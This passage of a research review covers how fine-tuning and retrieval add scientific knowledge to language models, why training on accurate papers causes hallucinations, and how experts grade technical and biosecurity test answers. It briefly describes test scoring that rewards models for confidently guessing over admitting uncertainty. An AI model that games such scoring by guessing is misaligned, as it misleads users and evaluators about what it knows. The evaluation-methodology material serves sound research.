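Training taught the models something, since they had been unsure of all these claims before, but it left far more confident errors than the prompt did. Combining training with the prompt helped the larger model only slightly, bringing it to 80.5%.

Putting a new abstract in the prompt led both models to make many more errors when they had to state the findings of older papers. When they only had to judge claims about older papers, the larger model preserved 10.9 points more of its knowledge than it did with training, while the smaller one preserved 10.7 points less. *SCIENCEMETER* attributes this difference to large models' greater ability to ignore irrelevant text.

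This is the best case for retrieval on new papers, because nobody had to search for the right one. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues had models rely on a real search, most of the advantage disappeared. On three sets of medical exam questions, searching research abstracts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 82.8% to 80.9% and raised a 70-billion-weight Llama's from 86.4% to 86.9%. The clearest gain came on questions that experts had based on the biomedical literature, where the collection was most likely to contain the answer. Changing the model made more difference than changing the search method or the collection.

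Earlier work was more favorable to retrieval. Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found gains of up to 18% from retrieval, mostly with larger models of that time, and another in which retrieval added knowledge more effectively than fine-tuning, again mainly for large models. *MedBioRAG* (2025) combined the two methods in GPT-4o, one of the few times researchers have tuned a large commercial model for this purpose. It reports that tuning improved the model's biomedical answers, and that the tuned model with a search system beat the untuned model without one. Because the second comparison changed both tuning and search, it can't show which contributed more.

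If a question is about what a particular paper found and the reader can locate the paper, putting it in the prompt probably works better than further training. Training is more useful when a small model needs a field's vocabulary or has to produce answers in a fixed form. Doll and colleagues similarly doubt that continued pretraining alone is the most effective tool where factual precision matters most, and they recommend retrieval from curated sources alongside it.

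### What decides the outcome

How much a model gains probably depends most on what it already knew. The models in *SCIENCEMETER* learned more than half the new claims from papers that could not have been in their earlier training data, while medical models often gained nothing from further training on medical text. In Doll and colleagues' results, the older 7-billion-weight model improved clearly, but the newer 8-billion-weight model's scores on the multiple-choice questions barely changed after training on the same text. The small difference in size is unlikely to explain this. The newer model may have had less left to learn, which may also be why the virology training made no difference to Llama-2. However, the newer model's developer has not published its training data, which could also have included some of the test questions.

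The effects of model size and amount of text are harder to separate. At 0.1 billion weights, training on more than a billion tokens of medical text left exam scores almost unchanged. At several billion weights, Doll and colleagues saw accuracy rise through the first four billion tokens or so and then flatten. They also cite a 2025 study of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, trained on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialised model did better at every size, and its advantage for a given amount of computing grew with size. Fesser and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with the smaller model gaining more from its preliminary training. Both findings can be true, because a larger model has more room for new facts but has usually already learned more of the existing ones.

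Whether further training appears to help can depend on the measure. Muneeb and Ascher's assistant appeared greatly improved on one score but level with an untuned rival on another. Exam questions are also a limited measure. Using a test built from hospital data, Ren and colleagues found a large gap between models' exam results and their accuracy on real clinical decisions, even for advanced general models.

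Results from small models are a poor guide to how many facts a large one would gain. The experiments that followed models through training, by Doll and colleagues and by Fesser and colleagues, used models with at most 8 billion weights. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are much stronger and have probably already been trained on most of the open literature that a user would choose, which suggests that further training on old papers would bring small gains. The gains could be larger for new or unpublished findings, but the small-model experiments don't show how much larger. The warning about style probably carries over better to large models, since the same training objective rewards fluent jargon at any size. The effect may be weaker, though, because in Doll and colleagues' experiment, vocabulary changed less in larger models.

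## Why can training on accurate papers produce false statements?

There are two main reasons. The training objective rewards the wording most likely to come next, whether or not it is true, so a model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with something plausible. Learning new facts can also damage what the model learned earlier, so that it gets questions wrong that it used to get right. Both problems arise even when the papers contain no errors, though errors would make them worse. These problems may partly explain why some medical models did worse than the general models they came from.

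### What the training loss rewards

The training loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Suppose a paper on engineering history contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.25. The loss for that token is −log 0.25, or 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. If a misprint had changed the year to 1923, training would have raised the probability of "1923" instead.

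The training loss doesn't favour true alternatives to a paper's wording over false ones. At each step, training raises the model's score for the token that came next and lowers its score for every other token in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "the drug lowers blood pressure", and the model gave "lowers" a probability of 0.5, "reduces" 0.3 and "raises" 0.1. Training then lowers the score for "reduces" three times as much as the score for "raises", even though "reduces" would have been correct and "raises" could be dangerous.

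Models still learn many facts from accurate text, but they have trouble with those that appear only once or twice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a pretrained model will make errors about such facts even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof treats the model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a high enough probability. They test this judge on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones, and show that

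error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − corrections.

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Minimising the loss encourages this match. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If the second also holds, a model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays would get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them itself.

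A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. Research papers contain many facts that are rarely repeated, such as the number of patients in a small trial or the year of a minor reference. This probably helps explain why models invent references so often.

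The proof covers pretrained models, and developers can later train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. The usual tests discourage this by giving that answer the same score as a wrong one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

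### Sorting facts into known and unknown

None of this explains why a model would lose facts it already had. To study that, researchers need to know what the model could recall before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised the test that later studies have used. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model short factual questions with answers from Wikidata, an open database of facts, repeating each question 170 times with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its first-choice answer was always right. Facts it recalled only some of the time fell between the two.

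They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the total number the same, and tested it on facts outside the fine-tuning set. The model had to answer from what it had learned before fine-tuning, so a falling score meant that it was losing facts or could no longer recall them.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, the unknown facts did almost no harm. The damage came as training continued and the model finally learned them. A simple formula described the results well:

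accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. With an even mixture, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, and learning both halves gives about 36.4%. These scores are low partly because the test included many facts that the model had never known.

In the most extreme case, the training set contained only unknown facts. At its best point, the model still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly, but by the end of training it answered only 55.8% correctly. Some harm also spread to kinds of question not in the training set. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

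### How many old facts does a model lose?

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single closed model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models, mainly a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and set aside other highly known facts for testing. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

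Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% within one or two passes through the data, while the model was still learning the format of the questions. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

For every 1,000 facts that the model could reliably recall beforehand, it answered about 930 correctly at its best point in training and 780 at the end. About 150 answers had become wrong while the model was learning true facts. Training on known facts alone would have left about 958 correct. The model did learn nearly 95% of the 8,000 new facts, or about 7,600. Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends on how many old facts were at risk, which can't be determined from a test sample.

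The model lost more old facts when it learned more new ones. Kaplan and colleagues also trained versions in which only some parts of the model could change, which limited how many new facts it could learn. A version that learned 1% of the new facts answered 93% of the old ones correctly, compared with 88% for one that learned 24% and 78% for one that learned 94%.

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended up 11 or 12 percentage points less accurate than when they were trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts that they had recalled only some of the time, from 63% to 45% in one model and from 68% to 49% in the other. A general model probably recalls much of its specialist knowledge this unreliably, so the headline figure of 15 points may understate the risk in technical subjects.

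The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples of general instructions and answers. Its accuracy on known facts rose at first and then fell by 7.4 points, ending 2.6 points below where it had started. On the 229 test questions, that is about six fewer correct answers. Published remedies cut the loss in the main experiment to about two points.

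### Three explanations and a test with made-up names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is limited capacity. The model has a fixed number of weights, so once it is nearly full, new facts push out old ones. The second is a learned habit of always answering. Every training example supplies an answer, even to questions the model could not have answered, so the model may learn to answer even when it has no basis for doing so. The third is interference. If a model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, changing one fact will disturb similar ones.

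To separate these, they made up many places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned all the new answers in both cases. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the place-like names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

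The model stored a million facts about codes with little damage, which is strong evidence that limited capacity isn't the cause. A general habit of answering is also a less likely cause, because both groups of questions would have taught it equally well. Interference predicts the difference because, unlike a random code, "Bergadena" resembles real place names.

Kaplan and colleagues then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each place-like name with pieces of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled its representation of real cities. A score of 1 meant that the two representations pointed in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

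| Kind of made-up name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Place-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Habit could still explain the damage if a model learns to answer without any basis only when a question resembles those it learned the habit from. The damage would then also grow with similarity. Gekhman and colleagues found that the decline stopped when they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". That seems to favour habit, but it also fits interference, because the model no longer had new facts to store.

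Kaplan and colleagues also found some evidence of interference in the model's internal representations. Its representations of the real places shifted by about 5% in the first pass, whether the new names it was learning were codes or place-like. After that, the shift stayed at about 5% for codes but grew to about 11% for place-like names.

### How one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a vector k, its key, and each answer, such as Italy, has a vector u. The memory is one large matrix, the sum of a term for every stored fact:

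W = Σ u kᵀ.

To answer a question about a subject with key k, the model computes the score uᵀWk for each possible answer and picks the highest. Learning a new fact adds another term to the same matrix, and this changes the scores for an old subject by

change in score = (a factor that depends on the answers) × ρ,

where ρ is the overlap between the new subject's key and the old one's. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Milan is in Greece" goes up slightly as well. Had the new place been a random code, ρ would have been smaller, and so would the change.

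A single change of this kind rarely matters, but M new facts produce a disturbance that grows roughly with the square root of M times the average squared overlap. The model gives a wrong answer once the disturbance exceeds the right answer's original lead over the next-best answer. This would also explain why the model lost so many of its less reliable facts, where that lead was already small.

The formula puts the four kinds of name in the right order, but it should not be relied on for much more. If we use the similarities in the table as overlaps, it gives 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million codes and 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000, for 10,000 place-like names. It therefore predicts more harm from the codes, but they did less. Raw similarity probably overstates how much the codes overlap with city names, since language models often give even unrelated words fairly similar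 representations. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to which facts are most at risk.

### Evidence from other experiments

A different research group found the same kind of damage using invented biographies. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first taught a model the birth year, death year, university and field of study of about 2,000 made-up people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people, except that the questions on one of the four attributes were about people new to the model. After three passes through the data, they tested the model on the familiar people left out of the fine-tuning. Its accuracy on that attribute was less than half what it was when all the training questions were about familiar people. For birth years, it was 25% instead of 55%. Accuracy on the other three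 attributes fell much less.

Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that weights some words in a model's input more than others. After learning about unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. It would then tend to produce an answer that fits the type of question, such as a plausible birth year, but depends little on whom the question is about.

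They also reworded the training questions to test how the damage spreads. Accuracy fell by about 17 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues traced the damage to similar names, whereas here it followed similar wording. Both results suggest that new facts do the most harm to whatever resembles them on the surface. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the questions about codes and those about place-like names had the same wording but did very different amounts of damage.

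One of their additional experiments comes closer to training on papers. They combined the questions and answers into plain text and trained the model on that text with the ordinary next-word objective. The damage was fairly mild in a short run, but with ten times as much text, accuracy on birth years was 13%, compared with 82% for a model trained only on familiar people. The text was still made up of short questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm ordinary scientific prose would do.

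In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common, and only later where each person was born. As soon as they could recall facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly corrupted the stored facts about the earlier ones.

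Porwal and colleagues tested whether a model learns the new facts it is trained on. Their version of Llama-2 was trained on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library, and they tested it on 39 names of functions and settings. The model correctly described 20 of the 23 whose purpose was easy to guess from the name, such as "cancel_job", but only 3 of the 16 with less obvious names. It could not name any of those 3 from a description of what the function did. Even with the easier names, it usually failed to pick the right name from a list of similar ones.

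Porwal and colleagues' tuned model had picked up the library's vocabulary and could make sensible guesses from it, but it had learned little about what the functions did. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models are slow to learn unfamiliar facts, and with Dang and colleagues' finding that they can rely on surrounding words instead. Porwal and colleagues did not test whether the model had lost older knowledge. Their dataset was tiny, and another AI model graded most of the answers.

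### From single facts to technical procedures

Almost all this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer, such as which country a town is in. Researchers choose these questions because they are easy to mark and because one fact can't be worked out from another. The findings in a scientific paper, however, often connect to things the model already knows. This might make them easier to learn, or it might create more overlap and so more interference, but none of these experiments tested either possibility.

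They also tested models that had many unfamiliar facts to learn, often over repeated passes. Recent large models have probably seen most older papers already, so further training on those papers should do less damage. The brief virology training in the 2023 study probably also did little damage, so most of the false statements that participants saw would have come from the original model.

Technical instructions can also fail because they leave out a necessary step, such as adding the hot milk slowly when making custard. A model can learn to omit such steps from accurate sources. A cookbook for professional chefs may leave the step out because chefs already know it, and a model trained on such books gets a lower loss by leaving it out too. Scientists also write methods sections for other specialists and omit much that those readers take for granted.

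A model can also make errors by separating a fact from its context. For example, one accurate recipe bakes a cake at 180 °C in a conventional oven, and another bakes it at 160 °C in a fan oven. If the model combines 180 °C with the fan oven, the cake burns, even though both sources are right and every word of the output is likely. A test that checks one fact at a time would miss this error, just as it would miss an omitted step in a recipe.

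## How do experts judge a model's technical answers, and how far can they be trusted?

Someone who knows the subject has to read the whole answer to catch an omitted step or a fact in the wrong context. Experts do this fairly well. In recent medical studies, their verdicts matched far more often than they would by chance. They agreed least on whether an answer applied sound knowledge properly to the case at hand, which often decides whether technical advice works. When the subject is hazardous, testers withhold the model's answers, so outsiders can't repeat the grading.

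### Deciding in advance what counts as correct

Expert grading usually begins with a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain and what would make it fail. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the 2023 study's researchers worked, grades free-form answers on one of its biology tests against must-have and must-not-have criteria. In a custard recipe, for example, adding the hot milk slowly would be a must-have, and boiling the mixture once the eggs are in would be a must-not-have. Writing the must-haves beforehand helps graders notice and penalise omissions, because someone who has just read a fluent recipe may not think of the step it left out.

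A rubric can be too strict. If it requires "180 °C" and the model writes "356 °F", a grader who applies it literally will mark a correct answer wrong. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that such rigid criteria can lower a capable model's score, while lenient ones let a model score by guessing. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. McCaslin and colleagues want testers to state who wrote the rubric, what their qualifications were, and whether anyone else checked it.

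Experts also need a rule for judging vague answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to label models' answers correct, incorrect or "abstain". An answer counted as incorrect if it contained an error, left out something necessary or was too vague to judge. Physicians chose "abstain" when they lacked the expertise to decide. Without that option, a heart specialist grading an answer about skin disease would have to guess, and readers couldn't distinguish the guess from a considered verdict.

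A rubric can list only the mistakes its writer thought of, and a model may make one that no student would. Graders therefore need some freedom to fail an answer for an unlisted reason. They will use that freedom differently, so each answer needs more than one grader.

### Hiding the source and grading separately

In blind grading, the graders don't know who or what produced an answer. In a thorough version reported in *LabCompiler* (2026), a project on checking and repairing laboratory protocols, two experts independently graded a sample of models' answers without knowing which model had written each one or what score an automated grader had given it. Hiding the automated score matters because a grader who has seen "4 out of 5" will probably look for reasons to give a 4.

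Blinding graders would stop them from favouring the version they expect to win when they compare a fine-tuned model with its original. But if the tuned model writes longer answers with more of the field's vocabulary, graders will still see these differences, and may be swayed by them or guess which model is which.

Graders also have to reach their first verdicts alone. If they confer from the start, they can all end up adopting the most confident person's opinion, and having several graders then adds little. In the German study, the physicians graded without discussion. All ten graded the answers to 200 questions. Two graded each of the other 3,600 sets of answers, and if they disagreed on an answer, another physician graded that set.

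Grading developers' safety reports also takes judgement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most of the tests in those reports, two analysts separately decided whether the developer had met each criterion and wrote down why. All three then met to discuss the reasons and try to reach consensus, and voted in the few cases where they couldn't. The written reasons make it harder for someone to drop a sound objection just because the others don't share it.

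The rule for settling disagreements between graders can greatly change the result. Suppose three graders, whose mistakes are independent, each notice a particular error 80% of the time and wrongly fail a sound answer 10% of the time. If the majority decides, they catch about 90% of the faulty answers and fail about 3% of the sound ones. If a single rejection is enough, they catch 99% of the faulty answers but also fail 27% of the sound ones.

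A hospital choosing a model might well prefer the second rule, but the choice is less obvious for a hazard test. If graders miss errors, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and if they reject correct answers, it looks safer than it is, so strict grading is not the cautious option it appears to be.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that a vote can suppress a legitimate dissent, while leaving the decision to one senior person gives that person too much influence. In their invented example of good reporting, the graders instead discuss each disputed answer and exclude it if they still can't agree, which removes 7% of the responses. The excluded answers are probably the hardest to judge, so the graders will look more reliable on the remaining answers than they were on the whole set.

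### What one missed error does

The ten-step recipe described earlier is right about 60% of the time, because each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If a checker catches four in five of these errors and corrects them without adding new ones, the chance that any one step is still wrong falls to 1%. This raises the share of correct recipes to about 90% (0.99¹⁰), but about one in ten still fails.

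Graders usually judge an answer without correcting it. Suppose the same person passes every recipe in which they notice no error. Each step has a 95% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong without their noticing, so a ten-step recipe passes with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Only 60% of the recipes are entirely right, so about one in ten of those that pass contains an error.

If this grader had scored the steps one by one, it would have marked 96% of them correct instead of the true 95%, a difference few readers would care about. But the same missed errors add nearly seven percentage points to the share of recipes judged to work.

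The figure of 60% may be too low because it assumes that errors are independent, and a model's errors probably cluster in the subjects it knows badly. If half the recipes are for familiar dishes and contain no errors, while the other half have a 10% error rate per step, the average accuracy per step is still 95%, but about 67% of the recipes are entirely right.

The assumption about checkers errs in the other direction. A second checker who independently catches four in five of the remaining errors would raise the share of good recipes from 90% to 98%. But if both checkers learned from the same textbook and overlook the same things, the share stays at 90%. They would also agree perfectly, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that they were right.

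### Agreement beyond chance

Even with that limitation, agreement is worth measuring, because graders who disagree can't all be right. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It has an obvious flaw. If both accept most answers, they will often agree even if neither has read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

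A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two graders judge the same 100 answers.

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First grader rejects | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 82 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.82. The first grader accepts 80 answers and the second accepts 78. If they had made these choices at random, both would accept an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624, and both would reject it with probability 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044. Chance agreement is therefore 0.668, and

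κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.152 / 0.332 ≈ 0.46.

The graders have achieved a little less than half of the agreement that was available beyond chance. 82% sounded better.

The table shows that the two graders often disagreed about which answers were false. Of the 30 answers that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 12. Their overall scores for the model were almost the same, at 80% and 78%, so publishing only those totals would give the impression of near-perfect agreement.

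Kappa, too, can mislead when almost all the verdicts are the same. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.01 for a score on which two groups of people gave identical marks 97.05% of the time. Nearly every conversation they graded was good, so nearly every mark was the highest possible.

Two graders can agree on almost every answer and still have a kappa near zero. If one grader rejects two answers out of 100 and the other rejects a single different one, they agree on 97. Chance agreement is 97.04%, so kappa is about −0.01. Whether these graders are excellent or useless depends on whether the three rejected answers matter. That can't be determined from a summary statistic, so readers also need the counts.

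### How far real graders agree

Among the physicians in the German study, the average kappa for pairs of graders was 0.612, which Philipp and colleagues call moderate to substantial agreement. One might hope for higher agreement on such a simple task, since the questions came from flashcards with one blank to fill in and the graders could see the flashcard's own answer. Agreement was lower partly because the researchers chose mostly questions for which no model had reproduced that answer word for word, so there were more borderline cases than in an ordinary sample.

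The physicians also rated how difficult each question was. Their agreement on this was poor, at 0.208 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that also has a maximum of 1. Hazard tests often rely on expert judgements of this looser kind, such as how much an answer would help a beginner. Graders who mostly agree on whether an answer is true may therefore still disagree about how useful it is.

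A more detailed rubric may help. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who had not written the rubrics graded one model's answers to 159 clinical problems, criterion by criterion. The study compared each physician's verdicts with a reference built from the other two physicians' verdicts, and a fourth physician decided where those two differed. The average kappa was 0.81, and physicians matched the reference on 92.3% of judgements on average.

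The rubric may not account for the whole rise from 0.61 to 0.81, because the two studies measured agreement differently. A panel's consensus varies less than one colleague's judgment, so it is easier to match. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the others, kappa rose to 0.709. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.71 with 0.81, although the two studies also involved different tasks.

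Agreement on single criteria also overstates agreement on whole answers. The three physicians made 1,296 judgements on 159 answers, or about eight per answer. If mismatches were independent, a physician who matched the reference 92.3% of the time would match it on all eight criteria for about 53% of answers.

The physicians agreed least on how the model had applied the evidence, with individual kappas ranging from 0.48 to 0.69. Experts can apparently agree quite well on whether the right facts are present and still differ about whether the model used them properly.

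The medical figures are only a reasonable starting point. None of these figures comes from a hazardous subject, and the medical questions had the advantage of published guidelines or reference answers. Agreement could be lower on obscure laboratory problems, or higher among a few specialists who all know the same technique.

### When the model outscores the specialists

Expert grading depends on the expert knowing more than the model, which is no longer the case on some tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer.

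The test covers practical virology, especially troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions that exclude general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures knowledge relevant to risk, but not whether a model could help someone carry out misuse from start to finish. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no image. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

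An expert score of 21.6% can reflect reasonable knowledge of the field, because the marking is strict. The recommended format is multiple-response, in which the person or model has to pick out every correct option. Suppose each question lists five statements and someone has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly. If these judgements are independent, that person gets a whole question right with probability 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Someone who judges 91% of the statements correctly scores about 62%. On these assumptions, the experts judged roughly three statements in four correctly and the model, which scored 61%, roughly nine in ten, so the model is still well ahead.

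Not every expert took the whole test. SecureBio notes that specialists often answer only a subset of the questions, and *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about such tests, describes the comparison as one with virologists in their narrow area of expertise. The baseline therefore estimates how well specialists do on questions near their own work. A typical virologist tested on all of virology would probably score lower. The model was given a wider range of questions than any one expert, so its percentage and the experts' percentage come from different sets of questions.

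The answer format can affect scores just as much. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI had tested its o3 model in 2025 with an easier version, in which only one option is correct. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The human baseline also comes from the harder format, so it can't be fairly compared with the 59% scores.

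If a test has fixed answers, specialists can use it to check a model that scores three times as high as they do. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the Beam report. Each question needs only a few people who know that particular technique, so a group of experts can together know far more than any one member could show on the whole test. By their answer key, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on about 39% of the questions it answered.

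Grading against an answer key works less well as models improve, because keys contain errors. If 5% of a key is wrong, those questions could account for at most about one in eight of the apparent mistakes made by a model that scores 61%. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and the key's errors would account for all of its apparent mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite work suggesting that this has happened on older biology tests, where scores levelled off well below 100%.

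Free-form answers have no answer key. The baseline doesn't show how well experts would grade them, since checking an answer with the papers at hand is usually easier than producing it. An expert can look up a cited value, ask a colleague about a step outside their field, or abstain. Experts who still disagree about an ordinary subject can test the procedure in the laboratory, but they can't responsibly do that with a hazardous one, so the grade rests on their opinions without an experimental result to settle it.

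SecureBio's own virologists also assessed GPT-6.2 Astra by hand, to explore its knowledge and see which high-risk questions it would answer. Experts can follow up on an answer that seems odd, which a fixed test can't do. But experts who question a model directly generally know which model it is, and if each has a different conversation, they have no common set of answers for calculating kappa. The hand assessment and the test score have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to have both.

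### One expert and one question

Most people test a model on their own subject in a much simpler way, by asking it a question and judging the answer themselves. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked two of Anthropic's Claude models and four open-weight models why a method of preparing clinical samples works. They ran some of the open-weight models at two levels of effort. One Claude model refused. Quick, who had written the question, graded the other eight answers between 60% and 85%. The two best came from open-weight models, and Claude Opus 5 received 75%. The test cost under five dollars.

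The post mentions no blinding, second grader or rubric. A ten-point change in a single grade would bring Opus 5 level with the leaders. One of the open-weight models received 85% at its highest effort setting and 60% at a lower one. With only one answer from each setting, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the setting, ordinary variation in the model's answers or the grader's mood.

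Quick gave a reason for each grade. Factual accuracy was very high throughout, and the answers differed mainly in how much critical reading of the literature they showed. Some repeated a published claim without mentioning that the study behind it hadn't tested it. Neither a checklist of facts nor a test score alone would have revealed this, and finding it took someone who knew the weak points of particular papers.

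Constantinides and Quick call their comparison a single example and claim little for it. It is good evidence that current open-weight models can write a sound technical summary of an obscure subject, but very weak evidence about which model is best. Because the comparison was harmless, they could publish the question and the grades, so a sceptical biologist could ask the same models the same question and grade the answers again.

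### Verdicts that nobody outside can recheck

When the subject is hazardous, testers can't responsibly publish the answers that experts judged correct. Such a list would be more dangerous than the model's unsorted output because the experts would have removed the false answers. More accurate grading gives testers more reason to withhold the results. Outsiders therefore see only a percentage and a description of the method, as with the private checklist in the 2023 study.

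Errors in grading are hard to discover because other specialists, who would be best placed to notice if a panel passed a faulty answer, never see it. Epoch AI, a research group, says in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the methods and results of most biorisk evaluations are often so opaque that readers can't know what they measure. It accepts that caution about hazardous information may be part of the reason but doubts that it is the only one.

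This doubt has some support, because developers have also left out details that would help nobody cause harm. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the STREAM criteria. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, but the best-documented test in OpenAI's fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. None included an example question, though a developer can black out the sensitive parts of one and still show readers the type of task.

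For tests that people grade, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to state the graders' number and qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what instructions they had, whether they knew the source of each answer, how many graded each answer, how they settled disputes and how well they agreed. A few sentences would cover this without revealing any answers. If a detail is hazardous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then publicly confirms having seen it.

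That confirmation has some value, but how much depends on what the outside body did. Reading the rubric is a weaker check than regrading a sample of answers. STREAM also explicitly covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test.

### Rules for the testers

If outsiders can't check the verdicts, it matters more who gives them. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. AEF-1 mainly covers the terms on which outsiders carried out a test, while STREAM mainly covers how the test was built, run and scored.

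SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and aims to follow it, including in its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. Under its published principles, SecureBio discloses who paid for an assessment and accepts no payment that depends on the findings. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports. Developers may see a report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they may not hide poor results. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

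This last rule is probably the most useful to a reader who can't see the evidence, because it distinguishes a report that omits a few illustrations from one whose main conclusion rests on that unseen evidence. It still depends on SecureBio's own judgement of what is material.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 checklist is much too weak on conflicts of interest. Its question covers whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman says this misses people who recently left the company, just finished consulting for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the evaluators answered "No" to the question about simultaneous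 employment while one of them was in talks with the company about a job.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't remove the incentive created by future access. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to grade this one leniently, even if a form discloses that interest. The criticism doesn't show that any particular grade was wrong, but it weakens the case for accepting grades on trust, and readers have little else to rely on when the answers are hazardous.

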